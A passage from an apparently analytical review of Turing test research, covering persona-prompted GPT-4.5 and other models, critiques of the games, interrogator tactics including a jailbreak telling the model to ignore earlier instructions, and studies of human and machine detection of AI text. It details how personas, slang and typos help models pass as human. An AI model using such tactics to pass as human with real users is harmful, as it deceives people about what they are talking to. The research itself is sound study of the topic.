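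The persona prompt, which *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reproduces in part, added a character for the model to play. The character was a 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture, was a bit nerdy and introverted, used slang, and didn't make much effort to convince anyone of being human. This character closely resembles the blunt young person who had done best on the public website in 2023.

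Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, in which it did best with GPT-4.5 and Llama. They then tested the winning combinations in new games, so luck in the exploratory study can't have inflated the final scores. But those scores are for the best combinations the researchers found, and an ordinary user's first attempt at a persona might do much worse.

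In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones said that one of the main difficulties was stopping the model from behaving like ChatGPT. People often text in fragments, so the model couldn't always use complete sentences. Spelling mistakes were harder to imitate, because a model told to make them tends to put one in every word, and they don't look like the mistakes people make by hitting the wrong key.

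The software again held back each reply, by a time that depended on the length of the reply and of the message before it.

With only the basic instructions and no persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and Llama's fell from 56% to 38%. GPT-4.5 outperformed Llama only when both had a persona.

Jones and Bergen find it striking that GPT-4.5 without a persona did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either group. But the groups were small. Across both, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100. GPT-4.5 was probably better than ELIZA even without a persona, but by less than one would expect given the sixty years between them.

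GPT-4o's 21% doesn't mean that it was incapable of passing, because it never had a persona in these games. In an earlier one-witness test, where it did have a persona, interrogators judged it human 77% of the time.

### Did the prompt writer earn the pass?

If the same model wins or loses depending on its instructions, perhaps the people who wrote them deserve the credit. Rahimov and colleagues make a similar objection to AI21's game, whose bots had invented life stories, slang and deliberate delays. They argue that with these additions the game measures how well a strategy of deception works, when the test should measure the machine's own ability to talk like a human. They make the same complaint about Jones and Bergen's one-witness test of GPT-4, and it applies equally to the two-witness games.

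Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction. ELIZA followed rules a person had written. A language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI when asked. Developers could also train a model to behave like the 19-year-old without a written prompt, and it would be strange to count the same conversation as a pass for that model but not for the prompted one.

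Turing would presumably have sided with them. He forecast what programmers would be able to make computers do, and he thought the work might take sixty of them fifty years. A persona prompt is much less help than that, and it differs from the help earlier chatbots received. Wallace and the other Loebner winners had to anticipate what people would type and write the answers in advance, whereas GPT-4.5 composed its own replies to questions nobody had prepared it for.

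The objection has some force against the choice of character. A teenager who isn't trying very hard can give short answers, ignore half a question and know little about history, much as Eugene Goostman could blame his age and his English. Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks cannot be enough for a machine to succeed, though they might make it fail, because in every game it has to seem more human than a real person does. This goes too far, since ELIZA had little except tricks and still beat a real person in almost a quarter of its games.

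They also suggest that the humans might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be easy to test. If GPT-4.5's win rate then dropped to 50%, its lead over the humans would have come from the character. Even so, the prompt alone couldn't supply the model's ability to keep up the character through five minutes of questioning.

The models clearly lacked the judgement to invent such a character themselves. With the basic prompt, they were given the goal but mostly didn't work out how to reach it. Bergen distinguishes between being able to appear human and being able to figure out what that would take in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. An interrogator can't observe the difference, since both produce the same messages, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much of the planning a model could do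 unaided. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one might write itself a better persona.

### What interrogators asked

Interrogators mostly made small talk. Jones and Bergen sorted each game by the tactics the interrogator had used, allowing more than one per game.

| Tactic | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about daily life, work or personal details | 61% |
| Opinions, emotions, humour and experiences | 50% |
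| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Checking awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the chat window | 13% |
| Knowledge, reasoning and current events | 12% |

Turing's sample questions, on poetry, chess and arithmetic, are most like those in the last group, which was the least common. Interrogators may have assumed that a computer would do well on such questions, or they may have been talking to strangers the way people usually do.

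Some of the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense words or hit keys at random. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had read before. Few people tried either tactic, and they may have been better interrogators who would have done well with any tactic. But such messages could plausibly work because models learn from text that people have written, and few people have written down how someone replies to a string of random letters.

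Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful. People have written for centuries about being in love and feeling the wind on their faces, and the models were trained on a great deal of that writing.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how the witness wrote (27%), including typos and natural turns of phrase. The second most common reason was how the conversation went (23%), for instance whether a witness kept dodging questions. Many could give only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most often correct when interrogators cited how directly a witness handled questions or whether a witness lacked some piece of knowledge. One interrogator chose correctly because the witness didn't know something that "any AI should know".

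Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators had caught ChatGPT-4 in much the same way, by noticing that its answers were too clever. To pass this test, a language model has to predict what an ordinary person wouldn't know and answer as that person would.

Some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret because they pool all the machines. For example, one of the interrogators' comments about how witnesses handled questions was that a witness always asked a question back. This describes ELIZA, which was easy to catch. Noticing this habit might have been much less useful against GPT-4.5.

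Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. People now expect chatbots to be polite and helpful, so they can mistake a rude, unhelpful program for a person in a bad mood.

Interrogators weren't very good at judging their own performance. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but how well the Prolific workers thought they had done was unrelated to how well they actually did.

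### Eight rounds and two roles

When only the five-minute results were out, Rahimov and colleagues criticised the two-witness experiment for its short conversations, which had about eight messages each, compared with 14 in their own test. The 15-minute games had 22 messages each, so the criticism mostly no longer applies.

They also objected that people switched between interrogator and witness and read the instructions for both roles together, which may have confused them. Jones and Bergen didn't run a version with fixed roles, so they can't answer this objection directly. But confused interrogators would tend to guess, and guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. Confusion could therefore have raised ELIZA's score, and perhaps Llama's among the students, but it can't have pushed GPT-4.5 up to 73%.

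The same reasoning applies to another of their complaints, that a good test wouldn't let ELIZA win so often. If ELIZA won only when interrogators guessed at random, about 47% of all verdicts would have been guesses. GPT-4.5 would then have had to win more than 90% of the remaining games to reach 73% overall, so careless interrogators would make its performance more impressive.

Careless human witnesses are a bigger worry, because they make it easier for the machine to win. Someone on a seventh or eighth round, with no bonus for being believed, might well give three-word answers. Still, people from the same two groups beat ELIZA and GPT-4o in more than three quarters of their games, so they can't have been so careless that any machine would beat them.

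Rahimov and colleagues suggest that repeated play could also mislead interrogators because somebody who catches one machine will expect the next to behave similarly and may miss it if it doesn't. Interrogators never learned whether they had caught a machine, but they could still have formed a theory about how the machines behave. The Prolific workers became less accurate as they played more games, the opposite of what happened on the public website. Tiredness could explain this as easily as mistaken expectations, and the students showed no significant change. In the 15-minute version, each person was the interrogator only twice, and both language models still won more than half their games.

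Looking only at each person's first game would be a better check. Jones and Bergen have published all the transcripts, so anyone can do this. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 of the paired conversations to test how well language models do as interrogators.

In Rahimov and colleagues' two-witness test, interrogators usually caught the machine even when it had a persona. This is a weak counterexample, because their model, Llama 3.2 1B, was about one four-hundredth the size of the Llama that Jones and Bergen used. Jones told Popular Science that small models can often match large ones at mathematics, while the very big ones tend to have better social skills. If he is right, results from such a small model are a poor guide to how GPT-4.5 performs in a game that consists mainly of small talk.

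*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later, separate test in Finland in which interrogators were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

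## Do more time, shared background, expertise or rewards help the interrogator?

When interrogators fail to identify the machine, critics often argue that they might have done better with more time, more in common with the human witness, more expertise or a stronger incentive. Researchers have seldom tested this by changing one of these conditions while keeping the machine, its prompt and the pool of players the same. Most of the available comparisons are between separate studies that also used different models and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the results.

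### Time

Jones and Bergen came closest to testing the effect of time with their 15-minute games. Llama and ELIZA did somewhat worse in these than in earlier, shorter games, but they also faced different people. The untimed games at Canterbury can't show whether more time helps, because they used another model playing a stiffer character.

A bet may eventually produce much longer games. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three interrogators and three human witnesses whom the interrogators don't know. Each interrogator then questions the three humans and the computer by text message for two hours each, about 16 times as long per witness as in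 Jones and Bergen's longer games.

The humans and the computer may all invent life stories. At the end, each interrogator says whether each of the four witnesses is a human or a machine, and ranks them from least to most human. The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least two of the three interrogators call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three humans.

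The ranking condition is quite strict. If the interrogators couldn't tell the computer from the humans at all, its ranks would be random, so it would have only a somewhat better than even chance of ranking high enough in any one trial. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

The bet is still open. Kurzweil can ask for a session before 2029 if he finds the money, and he wins as soon as a computer passes. Kurzweil wasn't impressed when Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, and he expected a long run of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a computer would pass under the bet's rules, and they have put the chance at 85%.

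In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) explain why they took opposite sides of a bet on the Turing test. Kapor argued that most of what people know about bodies, places and emotions is tacit and unwritten, so a computer that learned from books would lack it and could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expected engineers to work out how the brain operates and build a machine on the same principles, which would then read all of human literature. Language models have learned from text without engineers first working out how the brain operates.

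Kapor's argument depends on whether someone can talk convincingly about a life they haven't lived. Sociologists have been testing this on people for about twenty years.

### Passing as a member of a group

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University use a two-witness game in which both witnesses are human. The interrogator and one witness belong to the same group, and the other witness is an outsider who pretends to. For example, a Scot might question another Scot and an English person who claims to be Scottish. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) say the outsider needs *interactional expertise*, an understanding of a group that is good enough to talk like its members without being able to do what they do. People acquire it by spending a lot of time talking with the group.

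*Studies of Expertise and Experience* describes how Harry Collins tested his own interactional expertise after nearly a decade of studying physicists who look for gravitational waves. One of these physicists emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a real specialist. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two picked the wrong person. But the rules helped him a good deal. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and nobody asked anything personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate.

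Collins began in the late 1980s with games in which men pretended to be women, and tried without success to show that women were better than men at spotting them. Collins and Evans later refined the game and found that both male and female interrogators identified the impostor more often than chance would explain. This result is a reason to be wary of Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that chance level could be used in place of the man-woman game.

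Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, tested whether belonging to a group helps people spot outsiders. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road at a busy junction, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Three sets of readers then judged the descriptions one at a time: blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted students who had little contact with blind people. The table gives each group's sensitivity (d′).

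| Readers | Number | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 46 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted specialists | 39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Sighted students | 136 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind readers were best at spotting people who falsely claimed to be blind, and sighted students were best at spotting people who falsely claimed to be sighted. The blind readers were also older, averaging 56 to the students' 21, and they earned $25 while the students got course credit. But if age or motivation explained the blind readers' success, they should have done better than the students at both tasks.

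The advantage was useful but moderate. An unbiased reader with a d′ of 0.94 is right about 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a d′ of 0.44. Years of working with blind people may also have helped the specialists, but they were not significantly better than the students at spotting sighted impostors (p = 0.08).

All of these impostors were human. A sighted student who rarely meets blind people knows little about how they describe crossing a road, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of their accounts.

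### Thirty-six games in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a shared background to help interrogators against a language model too, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

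The researchers recruited participants through Tampere University in May 2026. Sixty-six people registered and 36 completed a game. They played remotely, with no time limit. Each was an interrogator and a human witness at the same time, answering one person's questions while questioning another. The software sent every question to a human and to ChatGPT 5.2 and displayed the two answers together, so that response speed couldn't reveal which was the machine. After each pair of answers, the interrogator picked the human, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Interrogators had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict on the whole conversation.

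Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt by telling it about the experiment and asking for instructions that would make a language model convincing. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35, a student or working adult who was used to typing quickly on a phone. This person should seem ordinary, not clever or helpful, and could leave sentences incomplete, forget details, dodge questions and be mildly sarcastic. ChatGPT also included warnings against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement.

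The resulting persona is a lot like Jones and Bergen's 19-year-old, which weakens the objection that whoever writes the persona deserves the credit for a pass. But the researchers still asked for a prompt, which strongly hinted that one would help, and ChatGPT 5.2 may have learned from published accounts of the earlier tests. They also added an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer. This stopped length from giving the machine away, but also gave it information about its opponent that it wouldn't have in most tests.

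### Working out the identification ratio

Sociologists score these games with the *identification ratio*. They count verdicts with the lowest confidence rating as undecided, then calculate:

identification ratio = (correct − wrong) ÷ (correct + wrong + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every interrogator is right, −1 if every interrogator is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equally common. If nobody is undecided, it is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a ratio of 0.5. Undecided verdicts move it closer to 0. If 20 interrogators were right, none were wrong and 80 were undecided, the ratio would be only 0.2.

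The final verdicts in Finland were 17 correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which gives a ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if this ratio did not differ significantly from 0, and it didn't (p = 0.87).

With only 36 games, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, which would mean an accuracy of 35% to 68% if there were no undecided verdicts. The pass mark was also easy to meet. The model would have passed even if 22 interrogators had been right and 11 wrong, with the same three undecided, because the difference from chance would still not have been significant. The result makes it unlikely that Finns can reliably spot ChatGPT 5.2 in this kind of game, but it doesn't rule out a fairly large advantage for either side.

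The Finnish study also can't show whether playing in Finnish made any difference. The researchers predicted that Finnish interrogators would do better than Americans had done in English, but they didn't run the same game in English, and the American results came from older models with different prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 might do even better in English, or about the same.

The Finnish games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but interrogators asked an average of just five questions each. They must have spent much of the time answering somebody else's questions or waiting for replies. By number of questions, the games were closer to Jones and Bergen's 5-minute games than to their 15-minute ones, although the players had more time to think. They are therefore weaker evidence against the complaint that machines pass only when time is short than their length suggests.

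Asking more questions doesn't seem to have made interrogators much more accurate either. The 178 judgements they made along the way had a ratio of −0.02, almost the same as the final 0.03. The share of undecided judgements did fall, from 24% to 8%.

### Misled by slang

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 judgements by what the interrogator had mainly relied on.

| What the interrogator relied on | Judgements | Identification ratio |
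|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| What AI can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a body and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Whether answers fitted what came before | 9 | −0.11 |

The two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the judgements, so the categories are a little fuzzy. But people who relied on language clearly did badly. They mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 cases, always as a sign of a human, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

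One interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness said not to worry so much about what other people think, leaving out a comma and using "mee", a colloquial form of a Finnish verb. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator picked the first witness as the human because of how the answer was written, although the Bitcoin tip sounds much more like a particular person's regrets.

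In imitation games between humans, language has usually been the best way to catch an outsider, because people struggle to fake a local way of speaking. ChatGPT 5.2, which was prompted to use everyday expressions, did this without difficulty. A shared background can therefore mislead interrogators when they trust a sign of membership that only human outsiders find hard to imitate.

Judging by signs of a personal self worked significantly better than the other approaches combined (p = 0.04), but those included judgements about language, which did very badly. Without these, the other three approaches have a combined ratio of 0.13, almost the same as the 0.14 for signs of a personal self. Looking for a personal self was therefore better than trusting slang but not clearly better than the other three, and a ratio of 0.14 from 73 judgements could easily be chance.

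### Climbers, programmers and other experts

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, used rock climbers as expert interrogators, who asked whatever they thought would distinguish another climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed as a climber on several topics but not on physical experience. Segersven and Mannila, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, add that it could reproduce climbing jargon and facts but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

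This is what Kapor would have predicted. A climber knows how it feels to be frightened halfway up a rock face, and may notice when a description is slightly off. But the Finnish interrogators who looked for signs of a body were right no more often than they were wrong. That result rests on only 14 judgements, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge. One used ChatGPT-4 and the other used ChatGPT 5.2, which is several generations newer. The climbers also asked about something they had all done, while the Finns had no particular activity in common.

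The climbing study also can't show how much the climbers' expertise helped, because no non-climbers judged the same answers. ChatGPT-4's remarks about fear might have sounded false to anyone. Arsal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same descriptions to blind people, specialists and students, and researchers could do the same with a language model's answers.

An example from Segersven and Mannila shows how hard it is to tell whether an expert interrogator is relying on expertise. A programmer asked two witnesses what they do when they get stuck. The machine listed steps: understand the problem, check the error messages, break the problem into parts, and look for help. The human said it depended on the problem, and that when really stuck they asked a colleague who knew the topic. The programmer chose correctly, partly because programming problems vary and partly because the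 machine's answer, with its many commas, read like a list. The first reason draws on programming experience, but anyone who has used a chatbot could have thought of the second.

Knowing about machines may matter more than knowing about the subject, but the evidence is thin. When Colby and Hilf sent out PARRY's transcripts, computing experts did no better than psychiatrists or chance. In the Finnish study, judgements based on what AI can and can't do had the highest ratio, 0.29, but there were only 24 of them, and their advantage over other judgements was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Most people who registered used language models at least monthly, but the researchers didn't link the questionnaire to the games, so we can't tell whether frequent users were better interrogators.

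None of these experiments trained the interrogators, but the Finnish results suggest that training could teach them to treat colloquial language as a sign of the machine. Interrogators who took it as a sign of a human and reached a decision were wrong 15 times out of 17, and the opposite rule would have been right in those 15 cases. The rule would work only until the prompt changed, so trained interrogators would need regular practice against current models and would have to find out afterwards which witness was the machine.

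### Rewards

Researchers have rewarded interrogators in many ways but have hardly tested whether the rewards matter. Rahimov and colleagues introduced bonuses along with several other changes, so their results don't show the effect of the bonuses alone. In Finland, participants were entered in a raffle for four €50 gift cards for taking part, whether or not they judged correctly.

Wellyanto and colleagues had 30 participants play a game about impersonating a particular person and paid them between nothing and $20, depending entirely on how many rounds they won. Interrogators were right in only 17 of 30 games (57%), which is not significantly better than guessing. Payment evidently doesn't guarantee good interrogation, but the study had no unpaid games for comparison, so we don't know how participants would have done without the money.

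Who gets the reward also matters. A bonus for the interrogator might lead to better questions, while a bonus for the human witness might lead to fuller answers and fewer jokes about being a robot. Rahimov and colleagues paid both, so even if they had found a clear effect, they could not have told which bonus caused it. Separating the two effects would require four groups, with a bonus for the interrogator, the witness, both or neither, all facing the same machine with the same prompt.

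Such an experiment would have to be large. If a bonus raised interrogators' accuracy from 50% to 60%, a researcher would need nearly 400 games with the bonus and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing an extra ten minutes, a shared home town or a training course would take the same number of games if it improved accuracy by as much.

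## What if the interrogator is a machine or only reads the transcript?

Some researchers have replaced the interrogator instead of trying to improve one with training or rewards. In a *displaced* test, people who took no part in the conversation read the transcript and give the verdict. In an *inverted* test, a machine gives it. The two changes are easy to confuse because the machines in these experiments also only read transcripts of other people's questioning. Being unable to ask follow-up questions is a handicap for any reader, but a machine may also notice patterns that people overlook.

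### Reading instead of asking

The psychiatrists who received transcripts of PARRY's interviews by post in 1972 were displaced interrogators. Colby and Hilf had no live interrogators who were trying to spot the program, so they could not compare the two groups.

Rathi and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. People who questioned the witnesses were right about 65% of the time, and people who read transcripts did 16 points worse. But the two groups came from different populations, which could explain the gap, so for their 2025 study the researchers recruited 50 readers from the same population as the undergraduates who played the 616 one-witness games. Each reader read 50 transcripts. GPT-4o also read the transcripts, with the same instructions.

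| Interrogator | Right about humans | Right about machines | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Students who read the transcripts | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, reading the transcripts | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.73 |

The last column, sensitivity, is calculated from the percentages.

This time the readers were only four points less accurate, which could easily be chance. The published z value (0.87) is also consistent with a real advantage of up to about 13 points for live questioning. The readers could still see the answers to someone else's questions, and not choosing the questions themselves matters little if the interrogator asks what anyone would have asked. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the live interrogators may not have known which questions would be most revealing.

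The readers judged GPT-4o with its best persona to be human 84% of the time, significantly more often than real humans, though they identified ELIZA as a machine in 88% of its games. The audience at the first Loebner contest had been harder to fool than the interrogators, but here a persona that fooled the interrogator also fooled people who read the conversation later.

### Watt's inverted test

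The idea of a machine interrogator is older than language models. Watt (1996), in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, argued that the Turing test depends on the interrogator's "naive psychology", the evolved ability to understand and predict other people. This ability biases people's judgments about which systems have minds. Watt proposed studying naive psychology by putting the machine in the observer's place.

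To pass Watt's test, a machine has to judge as a person would. It must tell humans apart from machines that people can catch and fail to tell them apart from machines that fool people, so a perfect detector would fail the test.

GPT-4o did badly by this standard. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the live interrogators was 0.20, and the student readers' was 0.43. But the students' agreement with one another was only 0.54, so there is no single human verdict for a machine to match.

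Rathi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines, but their percentages don't support this. GPT-4o's d′, which measures that sensitivity, is 0.73, slightly above the student readers' 0.69. It was right 49% of the time because it answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts, when nearly two thirds of the witnesses were machines. With the same sensitivity, it would have been right about 70% of the time if it had chosen between two witnesses, one human and one machine, and the readers about 69%.

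### Absent evidence and missed evidence

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) sets out to separate two possible reasons why interrogators can't tell a machine from a human. The machine's text may carry no trace of its source, so that nobody could do better than guess, which the paper calls a failure of *encoding*. Or the text may carry a trace that the interrogator misses, which it calls a failure of *readout*.

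The mathematics of the best possible interrogator makes the difference precise. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines two lotteries over all possible texts, one for humans and one for the machine. P_H(x) is the probability that a human writes text x, and P_A(x) is the probability that the machine does. If humans and machines are equally common, the best strategy is to name whichever source was more likely to write x. The error rate of that strategy is

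lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV), where TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

TV is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the two lotteries are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

If human witnesses answer a greeting with "fine" 70% of the time and "ok" 30% of the time, while a machine gives each answer half the time, the total variation distance (TV) is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, and even a perfect interrogator is right only 60% of the time. Human interrogators who score 60% on this question have therefore done as well as possible, but the same score would mean they had missed a lot if the best possible accuracy were 95%.

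A machine can pass because the transcript contains no evidence that it is a machine, or because the interrogator missed that evidence. If the evidence is absent, more training, time or software won't help an interrogator judge the same text. If the interrogator missed it, a better one could catch the machine even if the machine hasn't changed. Researchers can show that evidence exists by finding it, but they can't easily show that none exists, because they may have searched for the wrong thing.

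Each way of questioning produces its own pair of lotteries. Schnell points out that a live interrogator, who can choose each question based on earlier answers, can also try to make the two lotteries differ more. Someone who only reads the transcript has to work with whatever the original questions produced.

### Short stories, GPT-4 and GPT-5

Zhao and colleagues compared the differences people noticed between human and machine answers with the differences that were actually there. They used the Strange Stories test, short tales in which somebody lies, jokes or misunderstands, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. They collected answers to eight stories from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and kept only the correct ones, so that a mistake in reasoning couldn't reveal whether a person or a machine wrote an answer. Then they paired each machine answer with a human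 answer to the same story, which made 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

Each of 3,824 people recruited through Prolific judged one pair of answers. Half had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same tasks, each with pairs that included answers from its own generation.

| Interrogator | Machine answers | d′ when finding the AI's answer | d′ when finding the human's answer | Approximate accuracy |
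|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 77% and 72% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 66% and 56% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 65% and 28% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 91% and 90% |

The accuracies are estimated from d′, which Zhao and colleagues calculated separately for each pair and task from only eight judgements. Their correction for perfect scores caps d′ at about 2.56, so GPT-5's scores of about 2 are close to the maximum. Because these values come from choices between two answers, they aren't on the same scale as d′ in a one-witness test.

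People still beat chance against GPT-5 in both tasks, so it didn't quite pass. But establishing this took 960 judgements per task. In a study of 100 games, an accuracy of 56% would usually have counted as a pass.

People did about ten points better against GPT-5 when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, even though the two tasks are logically the same because each pair contains one of each. Perhaps they have a clearer idea of how AI writes than of how people do. Interrogators in two-witness tests are usually asked to find the human, which was the harder task here, so that wording may help the machine.

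To find out how much evidence of their source the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues measured twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. They trained a simple statistical classifier to pick out the human answer in each pair from the differences in these features. It chose correctly in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from human ones, but they still contained clear evidence, most of which people missed.

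The interrogators seem to have been looking for signs of an older model. GPT-4 had written longer and more repetitive answers than people, with fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many interrogators still treated length as a sign of AI. Those who used chatbots at least a few times a week relied more on punctuation and typos, and were better at finding the AI's answer but not the human's.

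The comparison is a little unfair to people, since the classifier learned from labelled pairs while each person saw one pair with no practice. The classifier's score shows that the evidence existed, but not that an untrained reader could reasonably have spotted it.

GPT-4's result of −1.11 is odd because it is far worse than guessing. GPT-4 behaved as if it were picking the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. Length was the most useful clue, but GPT-4 used it wrongly half the time.

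GPT-5 used the right clues in the right direction in both tasks, but its explanations were unreliable. It listed greater detail and a more analytical tone as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated both as signs of a human. People's explanations matched their choices better. An experimenter could reasonably use GPT-5's verdicts and ignore its reasons.

It's less clear that GPT-5 had become a better reader in general. In the main comparison, it judged only pairs containing GPT-5's answers, so it may have been good at recognising its own style. Testing GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each other's answers would help separate the two explanations.

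### Why a story answer isn't a conversation

Nobody prompted GPT-5 to seem human when it answered the stories. The clues that identified it involved typos and punctuation, which a persona prompt changes, so a few lines of instructions could remove them. The people who wrote the human answers weren't trying to seem human either, and interrogators couldn't ask anyone a second question.

A live conversation could be harder to judge because a persona removes some evidence, or easier because a good question can produce more and a longer exchange gives a machine more chances to make a revealing mistake. The 92.5% applies to an undisguised GPT-5 answering eight familiar questions. It doesn't measure how much evidence there was in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, where GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of the time.

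*Inverse Turing Bench* uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. A machine interrogator reads both transcripts in a pair and must pick the one with the human witness. The table compares some of these machines with the people who originally questioned the witnesses. Its no-persona column includes ELIZA.

| Interrogator | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
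|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, reading only the witnesses' messages | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People who asked the questions | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | – | – |

GPTZero, a commercial tool for detecting AI-written text, relies on language models' tendency to choose words to which language models assign high probability. Its accuracy hardly changed when the AI witness was given a persona, although the same persona made people and the best language models much worse at detecting the AI. So when GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, the evidence that it was a machine was mostly in the text on the interrogator's screen, but the interrogator missed it.

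The machine still passed, because Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator, who doesn't have a statistical detector. But the detector's success does rule out the stronger claim that the machine's side of the conversation was indistinguishable from a human's.

GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught it every time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that fills in templates, doesn't leave the statistical traces of a language model, but a reader who follows the meaning of the conversation soon notices that something is wrong. DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also uses word probabilities, got only 46% of all pairs right, so using word probabilities isn't enough to make a detector accurate.

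GPT-3.5's accuracy of 40% is significantly worse than guessing. Reversing its verdicts would have made them right 60% of the time, more often than those of the people who asked the questions. Like GPT-4 in the story experiment, it evidently detected a real difference but used it in the wrong direction.

The best machine interrogators here are newer than the witnesses they judged, and *Inverse Turing Bench* notes that these interrogators may have seen those models' writing during training. A detector might do worse against a newly released model whose writing it had not seen.

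### 72,191 tests, most of them very short

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Their 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes 72,191 tests with 1,916 human interrogators and 10 machine interrogators. They first collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. Three tasks used language (captioning images, associating words and chatting) and three used vision (naming the main colour of an image, naming objects in it, and moving the eyes around it).

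Most of these tests were very different from Turing's game, though the total is impressive. An interrogator judged whether a human or a machine had produced one caption, one finished conversation or a single word, which provides very little evidence.

People correctly recognised 67% of the human captions and 46% of the machine ones, while a simple classifier trained on labelled captions recognised 72% and 83%. In conversations, people recognised 66% of the humans and 47% of the machines, while a classifier that saw only one sentence at a time recognised 65% and 67%. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the classifier, so its text contained plenty of evidence that people missed.

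The classifiers lost some of their advantage when Zhang and colleagues tested them on systems that weren't in their training data. They still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people on conversations. When the researchers cut the training to the few examples that human interrogators had received in a separate experiment, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations. Telling people whether they were right didn't significantly improve their performance, which suggests that a short training course might not help interrogators much.

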